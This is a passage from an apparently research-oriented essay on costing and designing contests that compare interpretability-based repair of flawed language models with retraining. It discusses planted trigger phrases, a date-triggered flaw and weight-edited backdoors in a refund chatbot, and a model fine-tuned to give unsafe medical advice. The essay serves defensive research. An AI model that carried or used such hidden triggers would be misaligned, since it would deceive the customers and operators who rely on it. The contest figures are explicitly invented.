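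The failure rate depends on where the inputs come from. On the balanced set, the original profession classifier is wrong 38.1% of the time, so seven biographies are enough for a 95% chance of seeing an error. If only 5% of biographies are counterexamples, and the classifier gets 75.5% of those wrong, it takes 78 biographies to have the same chance of seeing a failure caused by the shortcut. In a population like the ambiguous set, no number of biographies would reveal such a failure. The refund chatbot has the same problem if real customers never write "per the March memo".

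A description can greatly reduce the effort of finding failures. Someone who suspects that gender is the problem can look only at female professors and male nurses, and has a better than 95% chance of finding a failure by checking three biographies. Level 2 can therefore lead to level 4 with almost no extra work when inputs that match the description are easy to write or find.

These figures also allow a rough comparison with SHIFT. At two minutes each, judging 67 features takes 134 minutes, enough time to check 268 biographies. Checking that many at random gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure if the failure rate is at least 1.1%. When failures are rarer, judging the features takes less of a person's time than finding one failure by random search, and retraining usually needs many more than one. But the comparison favours SHIFT, because it leaves out the resources needed for the autoencoders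 and assumes that a person can recognise the shortcut from the features. It also assumes that nobody has already labelled the biographies. If they were labelled, a program could find the errors without taking any more of a person's time.

Organisers who hand out 100 failing inputs for a flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs save each recipient a search through about 100,000 inputs. If the contest is meant to represent a developer who already has a file of complaints, the organisers can leave that search out of the budget. Otherwise, they should count it as diagnosis in the budget of whoever uses the examples.

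## What tools and reference models built beforehand are worth

A side may start a repair with more than failure examples, such as a tool that took months to build or an undamaged copy of the model. Three experiments from 2026 suggest how much these can help, and how easily a comparison can leave out the resources needed to produce them.

### Removing German with four tokens

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to remove a small language model's knowledge of German while preserving its English. German is a convenient test case, even though knowing it isn't a flaw, because both the removal and the collateral damage are easy to measure.

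The tool was a decomposition of the model's weights that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had already computed. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

**W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …**

Each part responds to one direction v in the activations and writes one direction u. Training aims for only a few parts to matter on any given input. The rest should be removable in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible. A language model then labels each part from the text on which it is active.

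To remove German, the researcher picked one part whose label mentioned German and no other language, and trained a single number m in front of it:

**edited W = W + (m − 1)uvᵀ**

Setting m = 1 changes nothing, and setting m = 0 removes the part's effect. The best results came from a negative m, which reverses that effect.

The competing method was LoRA fine-tuning of all 24 matrices, which trains about 55,000 numbers at rank 1. Both methods had unlimited English text and between 2 and 2,048 tokens of German. The method that used a single number needed about four German tokens to reduce the model to random guessing on German with almost no harm to its English. LoRA needed 32 at both rank 1 and rank 4.

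The researcher meant to preserve everything except German, but mistakenly used data that trained both methods to preserve only English. LoRA often wrecked the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, apparently because the part it changed also responds to Italian, which the part's label omitted. LoRA still damaged all three languages when restricted to the one matrix that contains this part, so knowing which matrix to edit was not enough to protect them.

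The researcher concedes that the comparison is in a sense "cheating", because the decomposition and its labels had already used German text. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the roughly 52 billion used to train the model. If only one token in 10,000 was German, its training data included 1.3 million German tokens, while using it reduced the number of German tokens needed later by 28. The count of four also leaves out the German text in the development set, which the researcher used to choose the learning rate for both methods.

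The edit's better selectivity is harder to attribute to how the budgets were counted, but retraining didn't get an equal chance to correct damage to other languages. The researcher first edited 16 parts, which caused such damage, then read the labels and switched to editing just one. A retraining team that noticed the same damage could add French, Spanish and Italian to the text it wanted to preserve, but nobody tested that. The labels would still help with damage that no one had thought to measure.

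The compute needed to build such tools may be falling. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained its decompositions on 2 billion tokens, though the compute also depends on the method and model size.

### Pasting in 17 attention heads

Another experiment from August 2026 relied on an undamaged model. For each question, a researcher ran both the original Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at 17 attention heads with the original's.

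To find the 17 units, the researcher divided the network into 1,008: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of other layers. The researcher tested the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most, one at a time, on multiple-choice medical questions, then combined the best ones, rejecting any that changed a score on unrelated science questions by more than a set limit.

A language model that didn't know which method had produced each answer judged the results on 36 held-out questions.

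| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Pasting 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removing one direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Pasting did almost as well as the original model, but like activation correction in TrojAI, it leaves the flawed weights in place. It also requires running the original model for every question. The researcher suggests building the change into the weights, but hasn't yet done so.

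The method also needed retuning for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The limit on the science score, carried over from Qwen, stopped the search after five units, and the repair barely worked. The researcher tried 13 settings and ended with 14 units, which gave 19 safe answers out of 30, compared with 3 for the bad Llama and 24 for the original. The method would have failed in a contest that allowed one attempt, so those 13 settings belong in the budget as candidate repairs.

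### What retraining could do with the same original

The experiment included no retraining. The researcher says that safety fine-tuning would cost more than pasting, but did not measure either cost.

A retraining team with the original model could collect medical questions, have the original answer them, and fine-tune the bad model on the answers. A team that had only failing inputs (access level 3) could thus get correct outputs for them (level 4). A thousand answers of 300 tokens each would total only 300,000 tokens. The team could also train the bad model to match the original's probabilities for every next word, which provide more information than the finished answers. Neither method requires inspecting activations.

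An even simpler option requires no training. The bad model consists of the original weights plus a LoRA adapter, so a team with both models can shrink the difference between them:

**repaired weights = original + α × (bad − original)**

This is the original model at α = 0 and the bad model at α = 1. A team could try a few values in between and keep the one that best balances safe advice against any useful skills the fine-tuning added.

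If fine-tuning added no useful skills, the best repair is to discard the bad model and go back to the original. The original model gave 30 safe answers, more than any method that started from the bad model. The researcher accepts this but replies that people usually want to keep what they paid to train. That is a good reply in general, but the experiment didn't measure any useful skill that fine-tuning had added. A fair test would use a model that had learned a valuable skill along with the flaw, give both sides the original model, and score how much of the skill survives.

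An original model can help a great deal even when nobody copies from it. In Li and colleagues' test on ViT-B/16, the help came from reference statistics.

### Probes that supply rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to help train Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, to make fewer false claims. Checking claims with a strong language model and web search is expensive, so they trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate the checker. The procedure works as follows:

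1. One probe marks the claims in a text, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. Gemma writes a correction or a retraction for each suspicious claim.
3. A third or fourth probe estimates whether the correction or retraction succeeded.
4. Reinforcement learning makes successful responses more likely.

Like Tele-LoRA, this falls between the two kinds of repair, since nobody looks for the cause of the false claims.

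The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Much of that came from running the probes while the model wrote and inserting corrections into the text. Doing this with the untrained model reduced false claims by about 31%. The trained model without corrections made 10% fewer false claims.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes' rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 in computing. Grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost at least $344,064 for web searches alone, at $35 per thousand requests. That makes the probes about 90 times cheaper, but the figure leaves out the labels needed to build them. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per request, this gives

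**(995,000 + 659,000) × $0.035 ≈ $58,000**

With that included, the first training run cost about $62,000, which makes it 5.6 times cheaper than using Gemini, not 90 times. The saving is still large, and a second run could reuse the probes. The estimate doesn't include Gemini's charges for reading and writing text, the cost of training the probes, or the researchers' time.

The saving also depends on how many grades people would otherwise have bought. The $344,064 pays for 9.8 million grades from Gemini. If more accurate grades allowed the training to succeed with a tenth as many, grading with Gemini would cost about $34,000, and the probes would not pay for themselves in the first run.

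Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions is a more realistic alternative. With the probes still finding false claims and the model's corrections inserted, it achieved a 39.4% reduction, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same labels, but reinforcement learning used more compute. It used about 11.8 million attempted corrections and retractions over 360 steps, while fine-tuning processed about 353,000 examples, counting repeats. The researchers tried two learning rates for fine-tuning and evaluated one run. The result suggests that the rewards helped, but a retraining team with 33 times as many examples might have closed some of the gap.

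They also tested a less resource-intensive judge by asking Gemma to grade its own responses in writing. When choosing the best of 256 attempts, the probes picked one that resolved the false claim about 34% of the time, compared with about 22% for Gemma's written grades. The activations evidently held information missing from the written grades.

### The price of a large set of tools

The probes cost tens of thousands of dollars and serve one purpose. Sparse autoencoders have more uses, and a full set costs more. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 of them, covering every layer of two Google models and a few layers of a third. They trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma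 2 9B, one of the models the tools cover.

These proportions give a rough price for Gemma Scope. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and a fifth of that is about 6 × 10²². *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on building a language model, puts the model's entire training at 5.7 × 10²² operations, or about €500,000 at €2 per processor hour. At the same prices and efficiency, Gemma Scope's computing would have cost around €550,000, excluding storage and salaries.

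*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is larger than its predecessor, Gemma Scope. It covers every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters and adds tools for tracing a computation across layers. The paper doesn't include a total for the compute, but Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

A repair seldom needs a complete set of sparse autoencoders. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100 processor, which would cost €48 at €2 an hour. A team that already knows which layer to inspect could spend less on its tool than on an hour of an engineer's time. Teams need the full set when they don't know where to look or want to trace a behaviour through the whole model.

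### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool costs T to build and saves s on each repair. After n repairs, it has paid for itself if

**n × s > T**

Suppose a company repairs chatbots built on one base model. Retraining costs €800 per repair, and using existing sparse autoencoders costs €300, so the saving per repair, s, is €500. If the set of autoencoders cost €550,000, the total saving first exceeds that cost at the 1,101st repair.

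That assumes the tool always works. If it works 70% of the time, and the company has to retrain after each failure, the average repair costs

**0.7 × €300 + 0.3 × (€300 + €800) = €540**

The saving falls to €260, and the company now needs 2,116 repairs. A comparison that reports only successful repairs would miss this.

| Tool | Cost T | Saving s | Repairs or runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, always works | €550,000 | €500 | 1,101 |
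| Full set, works 70% of the time | €550,000 | €260 | 2,116 |
| Three autoencoders, work 70% of the time | €144 | €260 | 1 |
| Reward probes, same number of Gemini grades | $58,000 | $340,000 | 1 |
| Reward probes, a tenth as many Gemini grades | $58,000 | $31,000 | 2 |

The savings in the first three rows are invented, since no published experiment measures s for a large set of autoencoders. The resources needed to build the tools are fairly well known, but the most important missing number is how much the tools save on a typical repair.

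The formula also assumes that both repairs are equally good. A targeted edit that preserves the model's French may be worth more than a cheaper repair that ruins it, and the difference in value should count towards s.

Tools also become less useful as new models replace the ones they were built for. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. To reach 1,101 repairs in those 17 months, users would need to make about 65 a month. Some people keep using old models, so the tools stay useful for longer. Adapting tools to a small model update also takes less compute than building them for a new model family. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning those for the base versions, instead of training new ones from scratch.

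### Three ways to charge for a tool

The same repair can look extremely expensive or very cheap, depending on how the organisers charge for the tool. In this example, the tool always works and retraining still costs €800.

| Charging rule | Cost of one repair with the tool |
|---|---|
| Full cost | €550,300 |
| Shared over 500 repairs | €1,400 |
| Shared over 5,000 repairs | €410 |
| No charge | €300 |

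The argument for charging the full cost is that somebody has to pay it before the first repair. A company can't download autoencoders for its private model, so a contest on Gemma that treats the tools as free could badly mislead that company. Full charging also stops a side from moving most of its work into the period before the budget starts counting. But in a contest with a single repair, it guarantees that any expensive general tool will lose, even one that would save money over a few thousand repairs.

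Spreading the cost over expected uses is closer to how businesses treat equipment. But it requires guessing the number of uses, and in this example the guess determines which method wins. People who build a tool have a reason to guess high. Interest can also fade. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team that built the tools has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

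Leaving the cost of building public tools out of the budget makes sense. Google DeepMind has already paid for Gemma Scope, and anyone may use it under a free licence. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, used Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model. An engineer deciding how to repair a Gemma model today can ignore what Gemma Scope's autoencoders cost to build, but a laboratory deciding whether to build autoencoders for its next model has reason to consider that cost.

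The choice of rule therefore depends on who will use the result. Organisers can leave that choice to readers by publishing the resources used for each repair, excluding the tool, the resources used to build the tool, and the number of repairs needed to break even. Readers can then judge whether they would make that many repairs. If the contest needs a single winner, the organisers should fix the assumed number of repairs before anyone enters.

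### The retraining side has tools too

Retraining also depends on earlier work, most of which is easy to overlook because everyone has it. The largest item is the pretrained model. Training EngGPT2 took roughly 250,000 processor hours, of which about 235,000 went into pretraining and only 4,000 into the final stages of fine-tuning and alignment. If both sides repair the same model, they rely on the same pretraining, and the organisers can leave it out of the budgets.

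A fair budget should also include things that only the retraining side uses, such as a reward model, a collection of labelled conversations or a program that generates training examples. These can be expensive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tries to align models from the start of training, reports that one stage using specially annotated documents took about 1,900 processor hours for a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 6,300 for pretraining. Much of that time went on processing padding, which better software would avoid, but a retraining team that relied on such a stage should still count a share of the hours it used. If interpretability budgets have to include autoencoders trained for other projects, retraining budgets should include reward models on the same terms.

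Rented tools are simpler to budget for, because the price already includes a share of the development cost. Prasad and colleagues didn't have to work out what fraction of Gemini's training to count, since Google charges by the request. Organisers could price a private tool the same way, by estimating what an outsider would pay to use it for one repair.

The compute needed to provide a clean reference model depends on where the flaw came from. If it came from fine-tuning a public model, the original already exists, and the organisers can give it to both sides without any further training. If the flaw dates from pretraining, there may be no clean copy, and training one would take another 6,300 processor hours for the 3-billion-parameter model. A contest that hands out a clean copy in that case gives away something worth far more than most repairs.

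## A contest worked through with numbers

This hypothetical contest illustrates how organisers could combine equal budgets, held-out flaw families, fault-free models and independent scorers. Its prices and results are made up.

### Planting the flaws

The organisers start with one refund chatbot that they trained privately from a public model. An entrant who went back to the public model would lose all of the chatbot's refund training. The organisers make 36 copies of the chatbot, plant one flaw in each of 24 and leave the other 12 without flaws. The flaws come from six families, with four copies for each family.

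| Family | The chatbot wrongly approves refunds when… | Known to both teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | the message contains a phrase planted through doctored conversations | Yes |
| Names | the customer has a man's name | Yes |
| Damage | almost any customer asks, because some weights are corrupt | Yes |
| Style | the customer writes like a lawyer | No |
| Edited phrase | the message contains a phrase planted by editing the weights | No |
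| Date | the system prompt gives a date after 2027 | No |

Both teams receive the recipes for the three known families and some practice models. They learn nothing about the other three.

The organisers also give every copy, including the fault-free ones, the same amount of further training, so that signs of training don't reveal a flaw. They round all the weights to the same number format and label the copies with random numbers, because number formats and file names can also reveal a flaw.

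### Separate groups and written predictions

One group plants the flaws, two teams repair the models, and another group scores the results without knowing which team repaired which copy. The scorers publish their rules before the repairs begin. A repair counts if it removes at least 80% of the wrong approvals on sealed inputs and lowers accuracy on ordinary requests by no more than two percentage points. A fault-free copy counts as damaged if its accuracy falls by more than two points.

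Everyone also writes down how many repairs they expect in each family and which statistical test the scorers will use. This makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards or to claim a surprising result was expected. If somebody later uses knowledge of the flaws to write a script, the scorers report its results separately.

### Dividing the same sum

Each team has $60,000 for all 36 copies and decides how to divide it. This budget also covers rejected candidates and failed investigations.

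| Item | Price | Interpretability-based repair | Blind retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor hours | $2 each | 3,000 hours: $6,000 | 20,000 hours: $40,000 |
| Agent tokens | $0.50 per million | 8 billion: $4,000 | 10 billion: $5,000 |
| People's hours | $100 each | 400 hours: $40,000 | 100 hours: $10,000 |
| Share of tools | Fixed in advance | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$60,000** | **$60,000** |

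The token price is low because agents mostly reread text from a cache. The interpretability team spends two-thirds of its money on people, who decide which features matter and check the agents' conclusions. The retraining team spends two-thirds on processors, mainly to train many candidates for each copy. The tool shares depend on an assumed number of future repairs, which the organisers publish so that readers can calculate the break-even point.

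The teams know nothing about any individual copy, not even whether it has a flaw. The interpretability team repairs 17 of the 24 flawed copies, and the retraining team repairs 12.

| Family | Interpretability | Retraining | Only interpretability | Only retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Names | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Damage | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edited phrase | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
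| Date | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **12** | **8** | **3** |

The interpretability team damages none of the twelve fault-free copies and the retraining team damages two. The scorers report these figures separately from the repairs, which TrojAI does not do. With only twelve copies, a team that damages none could still have a true damage rate of up to about 22%.

### When the price of an hour changes

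At the contest's prices, each successful repair costs $3,529 ($60,000 / 17) with interpretability and $5,000 with retraining. Readers who pay different prices can recalculate these figures from the quantities in the cost table.

| A person's hour | A processor hour | Interpretability, per repair | Retraining, per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2 | $3,529 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $2 | $2,353 | $4,583 |
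| $250 | $2 | $7,059 | $6,250 |
| $100 | $0.50 | $3,265 | $2,500 |

If a person's hour costs h dollars, the two methods cost the same per repair when

**(20,000 + 400h) / 17 = (50,000 + 100h) / 12**

which gives h ≈ $197. Above that price, retraining costs less per repair. It also costs less if processor hours fall below about $1, as they might for a laboratory that owns its machines. The ranking can therefore flip without either method getting any better.

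This calculation assumes that the teams would do the same work at any price. An interpretability team that paid $250 an hour would probably hand more of the work to agents, and might then repair more or fewer copies. An average cost also doesn't show the difference between families. Someone worried about the date flaw gains nothing from cheaper retraining, because retraining didn't repair any of those copies.

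### What eight against three can show

The interpretability team's 17-to-12 lead comes from only 11 of the 24 copies. It repaired 8 of those, and the retraining team repaired the other 3. Both teams repaired 9 of the remaining copies and neither repaired 4, so those 13 don't help to decide which method is better.

The exact sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the 11 copies were equally likely to go either way. Retraining can win none of them in 1 way, one in 11 ways, two in 55 ways and three in 165 ways, out of 2¹¹ possible patterns. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction as well gives

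**p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ = 464 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23**

A split this uneven would therefore occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Even a split of 9 to 2 would give p ≈ 0.07, and 10 to 1 would give p ≈ 0.01. Twice as many copies with the same proportions would give 16 to 6 and p ≈ 0.052, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Three times as many would give 24 to 9 and p ≈ 0.014.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat the copies as independent. The four date copies share a recipe, and a team that works out how to find one date trigger will probably find the others. Two families supplied seven of interpretability's eight exclusive wins. Interpretability leads in three families, trails in two and ties in one. A sign test on the 3 to 2 split gives p = 1, so the results by family provide no evidence that either method is better in general.

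Repeating the runs makes the problem worse if the scorers count every run. If each team repaired every copy five times with the same outcome each time, the split would become 40 to 15 and p would fall to about 0.001, even though no new kind of flaw had been tested. Repeated runs show how reliable a method is on one copy, but the scorers should combine them into one result per copy and then compare families.

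With six families, p would fall below 0.05 only if one method won all six. The organisers would do better to plant 12 families with two copies each. The total would still be 24 flawed copies, but a 10 to 2 split would be enough to give p ≈ 0.04. Designing six more recipes would take a lot of work, though.

Retraining leads 11 to 10 on the known families, while interpretability leads 7 to 1 on the held-out ones. The held-out result is only weak evidence that interpretability copes better with unfamiliar flaws, because three families can't give a p-value below 0.25. The contest also has only one team on each side, so the difference may partly reflect the people. Using several teams per side, or agents with the same underlying model, would reduce that problem.

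### AlgoPerf as a working precedent

Organisers can borrow some rules from *AlgoPerf*, a benchmark for training algorithms from the industry consortium MLCommons. Entrants submit an algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to train several neural networks to a set standard on identical machines. AlgoPerf doesn't involve repairs, but its designers faced the same problem of methods that look good only after a lot of unreported tuning. The original design, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), requires entrants to account for the tuning they need on each task, which favours algorithms that are easier to tune.

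*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition. Under one set of rules, the organisers tried five settings for each entry on each task and counted the fastest successful run. Under the other, an entry received no outside tuning, and any time it spent trying settings counted as training time, but the time limit was three times as long. The organisers repeated everything five times with different random seeds and used only the median, so repeated runs did not count as extra tasks.

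AlgoPerf also had held-out tasks. Once submissions were final, the organisers drew six variants of the known tasks, for example with a different activation function in the network. An entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original task. Ignoring the variants would have made little difference to the ranking, though two entries would have swapped places. The competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight processors each. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing the six variants with one or two additional tasks, though they note that the variants may have discouraged overfitting.

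That advice probably doesn't carry over to model repair. AlgoPerf's variants were small changes to familiar tasks, whereas a held-out flaw family can require a completely different diagnosis. That is why Li and colleagues' script failed on most of their new faults.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They tested 13 entries on nine tasks, and each entry had to use one configuration for all nine. An updated version of the Schedule-Free AdamW algorithm came first with a score of 0.57, where 1 means fastest on every task. It reached the target on six of the nine.

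They also tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms, and the best choice depended on the tuning budget. With up to five tries, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because only 1% of its configurations did badly, compared with 70% to 85% for the other three. With more tries, NAdamW and Muon have higher expected scores than DiLoCo. A repair contest run at a single budget could easily fail to show a reversal like this.

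The rankings also depended on how success was defined. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, one entry rose from twelfth place to second and the winner fell to third. Scorers in a repair contest should therefore also publish the number of repairs at thresholds other than 80%. Counting training steps instead of seconds moved no entry by more than one place, although entries that had run out of time counted as failures either way.

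The company Prime Intellect also found that changing the budget's unit made little difference when it compared AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The same two models led whether the budget was in hours, experiments or tokens. The company warns that its results vary a lot between runs. Still, both cases suggest that organisers should worry more about the size of the budget than about its unit.

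### Several budgets and access levels

The organisers of the repair contest could score each team's work after it has spent $20,000 and again at $60,000. They could also run a second version in which teams receive 100 failing inputs with correct outputs for each flawed copy, which is access level 4. The numbers of repairs might look like this:

| Budget per team | Nothing about the flaw: interpretability | Nothing about the flaw: retraining | Failure examples: interpretability | Failure examples: retraining |
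|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| $60,000 | 17 | 12 | 19 | 21 |

Interpretability leads in only one of the four comparisons. Reporting only the "17 to 12" result would be accurate but would mislead anyone with less money or a file of customer complaints. The full table lets readers find the situation closest to their own.

Extra conditions multiply the cost. The single contest costs $120,000 in repair budgets. Adding a third budget of $180,000 and running all three separately at both access levels would cost $1.04 million. The organisers would also need new teams or fresh agents at the second access level, since the first ones would already know the copies.

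Interim scoring avoids much of this expense. *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the July 2026 code-repair study, recorded whether each program passed after every retry, so a single run of up to eight retries also gave results for any smaller number of retries. In the repair contest, each team would submit its best repairs so far after spending $20,000, without learning its score. Two budgets at two access levels would then cost $240,000, twice as much as the single contest. The result at $20,000 would be slightly unfair to both teams, since a team that knew it had only that much would have planned differently.

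Testing fewer models is a riskier way to save money. When Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recalculated AlgoPerf's scores using only three tasks, the ranking changed substantially. If the organisers can afford only one addition, a second access level is probably the best choice, because much of the disagreement between the two camps is about flaws that nobody has examples of.

### Giving the diagnosis to the retraining team

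A method can do well even when its distinctive part contributes almost nothing. The second-place entry in AlgoPerf's latest results used AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past updates to the standard AdamW algorithm. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps long, so the average had almost no effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that did use the average came twelfth.

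Similarly, an interpretability team might succeed because it had good editing tools or tried many candidates, rather than because its diagnosis was right. Adding two arms to the contest would help separate these explanations.

In one, a new retraining team receives the interpretability team's written diagnosis of every copy, even when the diagnosis is wrong. For a date copy, it might read "approves refunds when the system prompt gives a date after 2027". The retrainers can then write conversations with such dates and correct answers. The organisers deduct the cost of diagnosis from the retrainers' budget, so if it was $36,000, they have $24,000 left for everything else.

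In the other, people who played no part in the diagnosis edit the weights using either a false written report, describing a copy from another family, or an empty one, containing only the statement that something is wrong. They have the same tools as editors with the real report and may test the same number of candidates. The comparison with the empty report is more informative, because a false report can also do harm by sending the editors to the wrong place.

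| Arm | Diagnosis | Fix | Repairs, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability-based repair | Its own | Targeted edit | 17 |
| Blind retraining | None from inspection | Further training | 12 |
| Retraining with a shared diagnosis | The interpretability team's | Further training | 18 |
| Repair with an empty diagnosis | None | Targeted edit | 6 |

These results would show that the diagnosis is useful, since it raises editing from 6 repairs to 17 and retraining from 12 to 18. But they would give no evidence that a targeted edit beats further training once the flaw is known. A laboratory might reasonably use interpretability to find flaws and retraining to fix them. If editors with an empty report had repaired 15 copies instead of 6, the diagnosis would have added little, and most of the repairs would be due to the tools and the search among candidates.

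### Evidence for including an empty diagnosis

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* shows how much such a control can change a conclusion. In it, Yuvraj Verma gave small language models 378 programming tasks and let them retry the ones they failed. One group received only the original task again. Two others also saw their failed program, one with a notice that it was wrong and the other with the real test output. A fourth had to explain the failure before trying again. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after up to eight retries.

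| What the model received | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and an uninformative notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and real test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to explain the failure | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Real test output did no better than the uninformative notice in the smallest model, and its small advantages in the other two were not statistically significant. Fresh attempts did best in the two smaller models. Verma had preregistered two predictions about the value of feedback, and both were wrong.

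The apparent effect of real feedback depends on the control. Feedback seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry, but the model does 6.1 points worse with feedback than with fresh attempts. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program returned an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Editors who receive a diagnosis might also cling to it after their first edit fails.

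This study concerns programs, not model weights, so it doesn't predict how an empty diagnosis would affect a repair contest. A language model can write a new program in seconds, while a repair team's closest equivalent is to return to the flawed weights and start again. The penalty for seeing a failed program also shrank as the models improved, from 13.8 points in the weakest model Verma tested to 1.9 in the strongest, and the agents that would repair models today are far more capable than the strongest.
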